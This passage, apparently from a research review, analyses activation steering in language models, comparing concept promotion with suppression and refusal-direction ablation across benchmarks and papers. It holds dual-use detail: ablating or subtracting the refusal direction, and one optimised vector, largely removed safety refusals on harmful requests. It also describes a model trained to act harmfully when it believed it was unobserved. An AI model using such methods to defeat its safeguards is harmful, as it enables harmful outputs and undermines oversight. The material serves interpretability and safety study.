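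Ordinary negative steering has a different problem on such inputs, because it subtracts the same amount whether or not the concept is there. At α = −5, an activation with 5 units of the concept ends up at zero, but one with half a unit ends up at −4.5, possibly far below anything the model produces on normal text. Later layers may then respond in ways unrelated to the concept's absence. The swap experiments don't test this directly, since a swap subtracts one concept while adding another.

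### Intensity instead of one pole

A vector may represent how strongly a quality applies in general, rather than one end of a scale. In that case, subtraction has no reason to produce the opposite end. Venkatesh's design makes this easy to see, because both vectors use the same neutral prompts as a baseline. Suppose that emotional news of either kind adds e to the activation, and that good news also adds p while bad news subtracts it. (For simplicity, assume one layer and no rescaling.) The vectors are then

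v_good = e + p

v_bad = e − p

Subtracting v_good adds −e − p, which makes the text less positive but also less emotional, so it pushes towards flat text rather than bad news. Contrasting the two kinds of news directly gives a vector that runs from bad to good, because the shared part e cancels and v_good − v_bad = 2p.

The same idea could help explain the inverted result in Llama, but intensity alone doesn't account for it. Venkatesh's positive words are mostly excited ones. If the later layers raise the score by 2 for each e and by 1 for each p, then adding v_bad raises it by 2 − 1 = 1. But real bad news also contains e, and it lowered Llama's score by 3.39 on average. The later layers would therefore have to respond differently to the added vector than to real bad news, which is possible, especially if the vector comes from an early layer.

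An exploratory forum experiment on Gemma 2 2B fits the intensity explanation better. The experimenter subtracted the activations of an "honest mechanic" persona from those of a car salesman persona who spins flaws as features. Subtracting the resulting vector at around layer 10 made the model report facts drily, even when instructed to be hateful or enthusiastic. Adding it in new settings made the text dramatic and, at higher strengths, incoherent, but didn't produce skilful spin. The vector therefore seems to represent theatrical style more than deception. The evidence is weak, because the vector came from only five questions, the experimenter judged the outputs by eye, and the only control was one random vector.

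Intensity explains the wagers less well. If a push in either direction raised the bet by making the outcome seem more important, most wagers should have risen a little, but the median change was zero.

### Longer activations

Steering changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Suppose h has length r, and its cosine with a steering vector of length 1 is c. After steering, the squared length is

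‖h + αv‖² = r² + 2αrc + α²

The last term is the same for α and −α, so strong steering lengthens the activation with either sign. For r = 10 and c = 0.1, the length rises to 11.6 at α = 5 and to 10.7 at α = −5, while the cosine moves in opposite directions, to 0.52 and −0.37. If the output depended mainly on length, adding and subtracting would have similar effects.

The available evidence suggests that activations encode concepts mainly in their direction rather than their length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes detected these concepts almost as well when the researchers rescaled all activations to the same length. Probes that received only the length did little better than chance.

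They also compared ordinary steering with a version that restores each activation's original length after adding the vector. Both versions give the activation exactly the same direction, and their effects were very similar at every strength. The increase in length therefore contributed little to the effect of ordinary steering.

Activation length did affect fluency under strong steering. One method rotated every activation until its cosine with the concept direction was 0.7, then varied the length separately. Making the activations 1.2 times their original length lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for the target concepts changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

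Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for everything other than the concept. At a cosine of 0.7 and the original length r, the rest of the activation has length √(1 − 0.7²)r ≈ 0.71r. Multiplying the activation by 1.2 raises that to 0.86r. This does not explain why restoring the original length did little harm in the ordinary method, which adds the same vector everywhere. The reason may be that the two methods move individual tokens by different amounts.

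All of these tests used positive cosines, from 0.1 to 0.7, so they don't directly show what activation length does under negative steering. But they make it unlikely that length explains why a concept returns. If longer activations mainly affect fluency, they might still account for some of the even part in the wager results by disrupting the answer format.

Comparing different vectors of the same length is another way to test whether only size matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* does this for vectors that represent simple word tasks. In Llama, the right task's vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four other directions had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54, but three vectors with other structure scored 0.61 to 0.67, and a random vector scored 0.18. So size alone was not enough even in Qwen, although the direction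 didn't have to be the right one. With only a random vector as a control, the effect in Qwen would have looked more specific to the right task's vector than it was.

### Scorers that count a denial

Some apparent returns of a concept could come from how researchers score the output. If negative steering makes a model write "I feel no joy", a judge that counts any mention of joy will mark the concept as present. The judge in the tests of the solvable model had instructions to count any related word, so it could make this mistake.

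Venkatesh's word lists have a related flaw. Of the six words on the negative list, "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary" and "received" are neutral, and only "sorry" suits bad news. A model that responds more emotionally to bad news could become less likely to say "noted" and so get a higher score. Venkatesh also tried two other lists, with words such as "sadly" and "rejected", and bad news still lowered the average score. But that check used responses to real news, so the steered prompts would need to be scored with the other lists to show whether the inversion in Llama still appears.

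The problem remains when a concept is read from activations instead of text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which Claude models were asked to copy an unrelated sentence while not thinking about a given concept. The concept appeared in the lens readings about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it. It appeared less often when the models were told it was irrelevant, but still more often than with prompts that didn't contain it.

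If the texts "without" a concept explicitly deny it, the model may represent the concept in both sets of texts. Subtracting the means to build a steering vector then cancels part of the concept, and the resulting vector may represent the difference between asserting the concept and denying it.

Scoring can't explain the protein result, since molecular weight follows directly from the sequence. It also doesn't explain the wagers, which are just numbers. Both results need another explanation, such as an unsuitable rule for negative steering or a vector that doesn't capture what the model uses.

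### Small changes of recipe

A steering failure may come from how the experimenter built the vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. The researchers tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts: fears, love of particular places, personas, kinds of expertise and moods. For each concept, they compared prompts that began with an instruction, such as to play someone afraid of marriage, with prompts that didn't.

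All prompts ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's reply. Davarmanesh and colleagues built vectors from the activations at each of these in turn and measured the share of concepts they could steer successfully:

| Token used to build the vector | Fears | Places | Personas | Expertise | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the reply's header | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
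| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

An experimenter who followed earlier work and used the marker that closes the header would have concluded that about 90% of the fears could not be steered. Using the position two tokens earlier made about three quarters of them steerable. No single position was best for every kind of concept.

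The last row shows Davarmanesh and colleagues' solution. At each layer, they chose the token that attended most to the instruction at the start of the prompt, assuming it would carry the most information about the concept. They also changed the labels, which are usually 1 for prompts with the instruction and 0 for the rest. They replaced each 1 with the token's attention to the instruction, because an instruction to be afraid of snakes affects the answers to some questions much more than others. With both changes, they could steer over 90% of the concepts.

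These results weaken any claim, based on one failed attempt, that a concept can't be steered. Walsh and Barkett steered at one layer and one token position, and used one vector for outcomes as different as casino bets and academic results. Davarmanesh and colleagues added their vectors at every token position. When they tested 25 of the concepts in Llama 8B, they got the best results by steering all the layers they considered. A similar approach might well have produced a larger effect in the Gemma experiment.

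The comparison is limited because the 512 concepts mostly affect the style and subject of an answer, where steering can show in many words, while a wager is a single number. The success rates also cover only promotion, and a recipe that reliably promotes a fear when added may still fail to suppress it when subtracted.

A failure to change behaviour means little until the same vector has been shown to change something closer to the concept, because the steering recipe could be at fault. Walsh and Barkett's label test was meant to be this positive control, but its effect was too small to show that the vector could have changed the wagers if the model used the concept. The weak correlation within pairs is harder to blame on the steering method because it comes from runs without steering. It still depends on having found the right direction, so repeating that comparison with directions from other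 tokens and layers would be a good next test.

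## Promotion and suppression compared in benchmark tests

A benchmark must test both promotion and suppression on each of many concepts to show how often a vector that promotes a concept fails to suppress it. The largest comparison of this kind builds on AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025 whose own steering tests cover only promotion.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They steered each model at two layers. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos", from lists of labelled sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that include it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers.

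To test promotion, they gave the model ten general instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 for everything else scores 1.5. The best strength was chosen using five of the instructions, and the reported score comes from the other five.

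They also measured how well most of the methods detect each concept in text. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection, AUC | Promotion score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature with the best AUC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
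| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of means had the highest average detection AUC, but prompting's promotion score was almost four times as high. Choosing autoencoder features by AUC instead of by label greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Sadeghi and Becker, who tested far fewer concepts, found a similar mismatch between detection and steering.

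AxBench's concepts are rarely related to its instructions. For example, an ordinary answer about noble houses in a fantasy series doesn't use casino vocabulary. Promotion therefore adds a concept that is almost absent from the ordinary answer. If the vector were subtracted on the same instructions, there would be almost nothing to suppress.

### An objective that covers both signs

In May 2025, five researchers, four of whom had worked on AxBench, introduced a way to train steering vectors for both goals. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, call it Reference-free Preference Steering, or RePS. Each training example consists of an instruction, an ordinary answer y and an answer y_c that contains the concept. Training the vector w takes four steps:

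1. Add w to the activations at a random positive strength, and compute L₊, the average log-probability per token, for each answer.
2. Compare the two answers, with the concept answer as the preferred one: Δ₊ = β · L₊(y_c) − L₊(y). The weight β is the amount by which the unsteered model's total log-probability for y exceeds that for y_c, or 1 if this is smaller than 1.
3. Instead of adding w, remove any positive component of the activation along it, and compute the averages again as L₋. The ordinary answer is now the preferred one: Δ₋ = β′ · L₋(y) − L₋(y_c). The weight β′ reverses the roles of the answers and is usually 1.
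4. Change w to reduce −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

At the start of training, this objective can train the vector strongly to promote the concept but only weakly to suppress it. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, and the unsteered model gives them average log-probabilities of −0.5 (ordinary) and −2.5 (concept). The totals are −50 and −250, so β is 200, which puts great weight on making the concept answer more likely in the positive half. In the negative half, the ordinary answer's average is already higher by 2, so the loss is only 0.13.

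The tests also use a different negative intervention than training does. Step 3 uses a one-sided form of directional ablation, which can't push the component below zero, whereas the tests subtract a fixed multiple of w whether or not the concept is present.

### Scores for the two goals

Wu and colleagues compared RePS with a language-modelling objective, which trains the vector only to make answers containing the concept likely when the vector is added. To test suppression, they subtracted the same vectors and replaced the concept rating c with 2 − c. They also had a language model rewrite the instructions to elicit the concept, so that there would be something to suppress. For the prompting baseline, they told the model to include or avoid the concept.

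| Model and layer | Promotion: prompting | Language modelling | RePS | Suppression: prompting | Language modelling | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
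| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

RePS beat the language-modelling objective at promotion in all six rows. It was slightly worse at suppression in the four Gemma 2 rows but clearly better in the two Gemma 3 rows.

The RePS vectors' raw scores are higher for suppression than for promotion in Gemma 2, and lower in Gemma 3. The two scores have different starting points, so it's more informative to divide each by the score for prompting. From the top row to the bottom, RePS reached 108, 83, 83, 58, 83 and 82% of the prompting score for promotion, and 86, 67, 76, 58, 80 and 82% for suppression. By this measure, the vectors were up to 22 percentage points worse at suppression in the smaller models, and about equally good at both goals in the largest.

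Comparing steering with prompting is an imperfect way to measure whether steering is better at promotion or suppression, because prompting may also be better at one than the other. Prompting's suppression score also depends on the test. Wu and colleagues trained further vectors on 20 rules, such as "use exclamation marks", and used programs to check whether the answers followed them. When they tried to suppress these behaviours in Gemma 3 12B, the RePS vectors scored 1.104 and the better of two prompting methods scored 0.815. When the user's message told the model to ignore its instructions, the vectors scored 0.870 and prompting 0.427. A weak result relative to prompting on AxBench's concepts therefore doesn't mean that prompting is always better at suppression.

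These comparisons cover only trained vectors. The difference of means scored between 0.158 and 0.322 for promotion in the four Gemma 2 settings, but the comparison includes no suppression score for it.

### How the scoring changes the gap

An answer that omits the concept but is otherwise perfect scores 0 for promotion and 2 for suppression. On ordinary instructions, a vector that had no effect would therefore appear to suppress the concept very well. Rewriting the instructions to elicit the concept solves this only if the unsteered model then expresses it fully. Suppose half of the unsteered model's answers get a concept rating of 2 and the other half a rating of 1, with perfect ratings otherwise. A vector with no effect would then score 0 for suppression on the first half and 1.5 on the second, for an average of 0.75. A suppression score of 1.03 would be only 0.28 higher than that.

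The table has no unsteered row, so the size of this improvement is unknown. The same problem affects the percentages relative to prompting, because if the unsteered model already scored high, any two suppression methods would look similar.

Suppressing a concept may also conflict with following an instruction that asks for it. If the judge rates relevance against the rewritten instruction, an answer that omits the concept could lose points for relevance, and a perfect score may be impossible. Promotion can also reduce relevance, for example when casino terms appear in an answer to a question about something else.

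Results also depend on whether a scorer counts uses of a concept or only checks for its presence. If each sentence in a 20-sentence answer has an independent 1% chance of mentioning casinos, about 18% of answers mention them at least once. Raising the log-odds by 2 in every sentence increases this to 76%. If each sentence instead has an independent 50% chance of using the past tense, lowering the log-odds by 2 reduces that chance to 12%, but 92% of answers still contain at least one past-tense sentence. Checking only for presence would therefore show a large success for promotion and almost none for suppression, although the push was equally strong.

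### Concepts the model already expresses

How often a concept appears without steering limits how much promotion or suppression can change its frequency, as with the floor on suppression in the solvable model. It can also affect the quality of the vector. Wu and colleagues found that vectors in Gemma 3 12B were good at suppressing emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language, but worse at suppressing the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks between paragraphs. According to the researchers, the first group differs more from the model's usual output, so the training answers carry more information about it.

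This explanation is plausible. If ordinary answers already separate paragraphs with double line breaks, an answer written to include them looks much the same, so the training pair contains little contrast. The habits people most want to suppress may therefore be the hardest to build a vector for. A better test would pair answers that show the habit with ordinary answers that avoid it, so that the two clearly differ.

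In *Steering by Influence* (October 2026), Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan report figures that help separate baseline frequency from the strength of steering. Their method gives more weight to examples that express a concept strongly. It estimates how much extra training on each example would raise the model's preference for completions with the concept. It then rescales and shifts every coordinate of the activations so that their distribution on one set of texts approaches the distribution on another. For suppression, they fitted a map from toxic comments to non-toxic ones rather than reversing a map that promotes toxicity.

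The table shows the version that fits all layers together. The promotion rows average over seven objects, such as balloons and churches, and the other rows concern toxicity. All rates come from a judge model, and the last column gives the change in the log-odds of each average rate.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Steered | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, objects | 1.8% | 58.4% | +56.6 | +4.3 |
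| Gemma 2 2B, main toxicity test | 34.4% | 1.8% | −32.6 | −3.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | 21.9% | 7.3% | −14.6 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RealToxicityPrompts | 10.7% | 3.4% | −7.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, objects | 3.5% | 42.0% | +38.5 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, main toxicity test | 26.8% | 5.2% | −21.6 | −1.9 |

Measured in percentage points, suppression looks twice as strong on one of the two named sets of toxicity prompts as on the other. The change in log-odds is nearly the same on both sets, so baseline frequency explains most of the difference. Baseline frequency doesn't explain the larger effect in Gemma's main test, where the log-odds also fell much further. The prompts in that test may have been closer to the comments used to fit the map.

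In both models, promotion had the larger effect, even when measured in log-odds, but the promoted and suppressed concepts were different. Suppression reduced benchmark accuracy much less. In Llama, promoting objects lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 55.7% to 41.0%, while suppressing toxicity lowered it only from 56.2% to 55.4%. One possible reason is that the model normally produces non-toxic text anyway, but does not normally produce text that keeps mentioning an object such as balloons.

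### Subtracting a reasoning habit

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (January 2026), Fang, Wang and colleagues tried to suppress self-checking in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Many times in each answer, the model checks a conclusion by another method or with specific cases.

They looked for sparse autoencoder features that raise the logits of words such as "another" and "approach", then kept the one that best promoted the habit on validation problems. Across the five reasoning habits they studied, 61% of the features chosen by their effect on logits could steer this model, compared with 33% of those chosen by how strongly they activate on such words.

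Adding the chosen feature made the habit more frequent in 76% of comparisons on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They then subtracted it at every step while the model solved the 2024 problems:

| Measure | Unsteered | Subtracting the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the habit per answer | 13 | 9 |
| Length of reasoning, tokens | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Accuracy | 0.467 | 0.433 |

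Uses of the habit fell by 31% per answer but by 19% per thousand tokens (from about 0.93 to 0.75), because the reasoning was also shorter. If the reasoning was shorter because it contained fewer checks, however, the figure per answer is the better measure.

Fang and colleagues suggest that constant suppression may remove useful checks. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. The 2024 competition has 30 problems, so 0.467 and 0.433 correspond to 14 and 13 correct answers, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment also has no random-direction control, so some of the reduction could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

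The 76% for promotion and the 31% for suppression aren't directly comparable. The first is the share of comparisons in which the habit became more frequent by any amount, and the second is the average size of a reduction. The researchers also chose the feature for how well it worked when added, which favoured promotion.

### Whether training covered both signs

On Gemma 2, vectors trained with the language-modelling objective suppressed concepts about as well as the RePS vectors did, even though that objective used only positive strengths. A vector trained only for promotion might fail at suppression because training didn't constrain what happens when it is subtracted, but these results are evidence against that being the main cause of the gap.

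In Gemma 3, RePS improved suppression by 0.12 and 0.09 but promotion by only 0.01 and 0.04, so training on both signs may help in larger models. But RePS also differs from the language-modelling objective in other ways, such as making the ordinary answer less likely during promotion. Wu and colleagues tried RePS without the negative half and rejected that version after testing it on a development set of three concepts, where they seem to have judged it by promotion. Measuring suppression with and without the negative half would show more clearly whether training on both signs helps.

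Training a vector for both addition and subtraction doesn't guarantee that it steers well. BiPO, the older method that learns from preferred and rejected answers, swaps the two when it subtracts the vector during training, yet its vectors scored only 0.17 to 0.22 at promoting concepts in Gemma 2. Wu and colleagues think this is because BiPO rewards changes relative to the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model close to its usual behaviour.

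Another approach optimises each vector on a single prompt, with separate objectives for promotion and suppression. A promotion vector maximises the probability of a chosen continuation, while a suppression vector minimises the probability of an unwanted one. Suppression therefore doesn't depend on subtracting a vector built for promotion.

Researchers tested both objectives on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Twelve vectors promoted a continuation other than a refusal, and twelve suppressed the refusal. On a separate set of harmful requests, the best of the 24 made the model comply 96.9% of the time, but only three exceeded 70%. Success depended heavily on the training prompt, so a dedicated suppression objective didn't make the method reliable.

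The same researchers also tested adding and subtracting a single vector in a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions when a prompt implied that nobody was watching. The vector came from one prompt on which the model behaved harmlessly. Adding it made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it normally chose the harmless one. Subtracting it reversed 83.4% of the harmful choices. An earlier contrastive vector had failed this test because both adding and subtracting it led to harmful choices.

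This comparison of promotion and suppression is unusually fair because each choice had only two options, and both tests started from prompts on which the model reliably made the opposite choice. Differences in baseline frequency or scoring therefore can't explain the remaining gap of ten percentage points. But these results are for the best vector the researchers tried, and vectors trained on other prompts were less effective.

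Suppressing a continuation can also remove the words without removing the behaviour. When researchers put a false statement at the start of Gemma's answer, the model often wrote "Just kidding!" and corrected itself. Steering removed such phrases from all the outputs the researchers examined, but the model still switched to the correct information, without warning. A scorer that looked for these phrases would have recorded complete suppression.

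## Refusal: adding a direction compared with projecting it out

Ordinary negative steering subtracts the same vector from every activation, whereas directional ablation removes whatever component each activation has along a direction. For a vector r of length 1, the rule is

h ← h − (h·r)r

The inner product h·r is the activation's projection onto r. Projecting out r subtracts 12 units of r from an activation with a projection of 12 and adds 3 units to one with a projection of −3, so both end with a projection of zero. Researchers have compared removing a direction with adding it most thoroughly for refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests.

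### Sufficient and necessary directions

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour on inputs that don't normally cause that behaviour, while projecting it out (ablation) tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour on inputs that do.

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for refusal, and projecting it out tests whether it is necessary, so the two results can differ. Suppose a model refuses when a request looks harmful or when the prompt tells it to refuse everything, and each condition has its own direction. Adding the harm direction makes the model refuse, so that direction is sufficient. Projecting it out doesn't stop the model from refusing when told to refuse everything, so it isn't necessary for refusal in general. If the model refused only when a request both looked harmful and asked for instructions, the harm direction would be necessary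 but not sufficient.

Both tests need a check on the quality of the generated text. A model that produces gibberish no longer refuses, but this doesn't show that refusal depended on the direction.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested both adding a direction and projecting it out in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose one vector, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They added it at a single layer but projected it out at every layer, so that later layers could not reintroduce it.

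In Llama 3 8B, projecting out the refusal direction reduced the share of answers containing a standard refusal phrase from 95% to 1% on 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

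They had selected each vector from many candidates, partly for how well it passed both tests on validation prompts. The result therefore shows, as they say themselves, that such a direction exists in each model, but not that a typical difference-of-means vector would pass both tests.

The ablated model could still write a refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, so ablation had not simply blocked the usual words. But Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. They found that it also distinguished harmful from harmless instructions in base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model can still represent a request as harmful when it no longer refuses.

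### How many directions refusal needs

Several directions can pass both tests in the same model. *Minionese* reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal. A successful ablation therefore doesn't prove that the ablated direction is the only one that controls refusal.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. They built sets of one, two, three and five directions, and either added a combination of the directions in a set or projected out the whole set. A set is large enough if including more directions improves the results of neither method. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model also found it coherent.

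One study examined two kinds of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For safety refusal, it compared activations on harmful and harmless requests. For general refusal, it compared refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless question.

One direction was enough for safety refusal under both tests, but even five were not enough for general refusal. In Llama, the results levelled off at about three directions with one way of constructing them, but ablation remained ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed refusal but also made much of the text incoherent. When the prompt told models to refuse everything, ablating the safety directions did little to stop them from refusing, as in the example with two separate causes of refusal.

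These results don't establish that general refusal has more than five dimensions. Wang and colleagues ablated only the middle third of the layers, so later layers may have restored what they removed. They also took the general-refusal activations from the end of a complete answer, long after the model had begun to refuse. The steering experiments with 512 concepts showed that token position can matter a lot, so directions from an earlier position might have worked better.

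The results of the two tests differ more clearly in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 11 directions from different kinds of prompts that a model might decline, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

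They tested adding each direction on 200 prompts, chosen so that each model without steering refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Ten of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 85% in all three models. The other, the direction for incomplete questions, had no clear effect in Qwen. The directions also changed how the models refused. Some led to warnings about harm, and others led to statements that the model isn't human.

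Ablation gave much less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the model no longer refused.

| Ablated direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a single category (range) | 0.0–14.1% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.9–73.5% |
| From a mixture of all 11 | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

Joad and colleagues also write that ablating the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the direction from their core safety category stopped only 1.8 to 14.1% of refusals. But the mixed direction's advantage is consistent across the three models.

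A simple geometric model can explain why addition tolerates an imperfectly matched direction much better than ablation does. Suppose refusal depends on one shared direction c, and each category's direction is an equal mix of c and a category-specific part that is perpendicular to c and to the other categories' parts. Any two category directions then have a cosine of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. Adding any of them increases the component along c, and a higher steering strength makes up for the imperfect match. Ablation has no such adjustment. If an activation has 10 units of c and none of a category's own part, ablating that category's direction leaves 5 units of c, which may be enough for the model to refuse.

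Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels the parts that differ. The average has a squared cosine of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/11) ≈ 0.92 with c, so ablating it removes 92% of c. The sparse autoencoder features that Joad and colleagues examined are consistent with this split between shared and differing parts. A small group of features is shared across categories, and many others are specific to particular subjects or styles.

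The number of refusal directions may also depend on how developers train a model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can raise the stable rank of refusal activations, a measure of how many directions their variation is spread across, and can make ablating a single vector less effective. A finding that refusal has one direction therefore applies to a particular model and test, and may not hold for other models.

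### Where zero lies

Ablation sets the projection to zero, but zero is not necessarily the level at which a concept is absent. Suppose the mean projection onto r is 12 on texts with the concept and 4 on texts without it:

| Intervention | Mean with the concept | Mean without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Resetting to 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ablation sets the projection to 0 in both groups, which is below the normal value of 4 for texts without the concept. Subtracting 8 lowers texts with the concept to 4, but it also lowers texts without the concept to -4. Only resetting the projection to 4 gives both groups that normal value.

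Arditi and colleagues' measurements show the cost of pushing harmless inputs too far. In Llama 3 8B, subtraction reduced refusal as much as ablation did, but had a different effect on how well the model predicted text (lower cross-entropy is better):

| Llama 3 8B | Unsteered | Ablation | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a refusal phrase | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| Cross-entropy, the model's own harmless answers | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.441 |
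| Cross-entropy, web text | 2.348 | 2.362 | 2.469 |
| Cross-entropy, answers from an instruction dataset | 1.912 | 1.944 | 1.912 |

Subtraction increased the cross-entropy of the model's own answers far more than ablation did, and the same was true in the other 12 models. But on the instruction dataset, subtraction did no damage to Llama 3 8B, so the apparent damage depends on the text used to measure it.

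Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, make the reference point part of the steering rule. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the level at which the behaviour is absent. Their rule removes the existing projection, restores the mean projection of examples without the behaviour, and then adds a chosen amount of the difference of means:

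h ← h − (h·r)r + (μ₋·r)r + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here r points along μ₊ − μ₋. In the numerical example, the new projection is 4 + 8α for every input, so α = 0 sets it to 4, the usual level without the concept, and α = 1 sets it to 12, the usual level with the concept. With ordinary addition, α = 0 leaves the inputs at their different starting levels.

Marshall and colleagues tested the rule on refusal in ten models. With the rule, Llama 3 8B refused harmful and harmless prompts at more similar rates for the same α than it did with ordinary addition. The rates were closest at α values of about −0.5 and 1.5, somewhat beyond those the theory suggests, so setting this one projection did not fully determine whether the model refused.

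The difference was most striking in a version of RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. Ordinary ablation made it produce strings of unrelated characters, while the rule with the reference point gave coherent text. The published comparison shows only one prompt, but it illustrates a problem with using ablation to test whether a model needs a direction for a behaviour. If zero is far outside the normal range of values along that direction, the behaviour may disappear because the activation is abnormal, even if the model doesn't need the direction.

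### What ablation does at the last layer

In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) study why ablation has little effect on refusal in some models and ruins the text in others. They ablate only the last layer's output. As in the solvable model, no later layer processes the change before it reaches the logits, so they can calculate the effect exactly.

Besides rescaling the activation, the normalisation before the output matrix W multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain, which one can write as a matrix G. The derivation has three steps:

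1. Ablation subtracts (h·r)r from the activation. Because G and W are linear, the logits change along a fixed vector, f = WGr, which has one entry for each token.
2. Rescaling divides by the length of h. The size of the change therefore depends on (h·r)/‖h‖, the cosine between the activation and r.
3. Ablation also shortens the activation, so rescaling multiplies all the new logits by the same positive number. This doesn't change their order.

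The most likely next token is therefore the one with the highest value of

old logit − √d · cos(h, r) · f

where d is the number of coordinates in h. The vector f determines which tokens ablation favours, and the cosine determines how strongly. In the solvable model the push was the same in every context, but here its size, and even its sign, depends on the input.

Dang and Ngo checked the formula by using it to predict the first token of each answer from unsteered activations. The predictions were correct for 96.1% of prompts across eight models.

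The formula explains why ablation can alter harmless answers. Last-layer activations cluster around a common direction m, far from the origin. If r overlaps with m, even a harmless prompt's activations have a substantial cosine with r, so ablation changes the prompt's logits. Dang and Ngo measure the overlap as |r·m|, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 in their models.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the overlap was 0.44. The average cosine with r was 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones, so zero lay about halfway between the two groups, rather than below both as in the example with means of 12 and 4. Ablation therefore moved harmful prompts only about halfway to the harmless level, and it moved harmless prompts towards the harmful ones. This would explain why the model still opened 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

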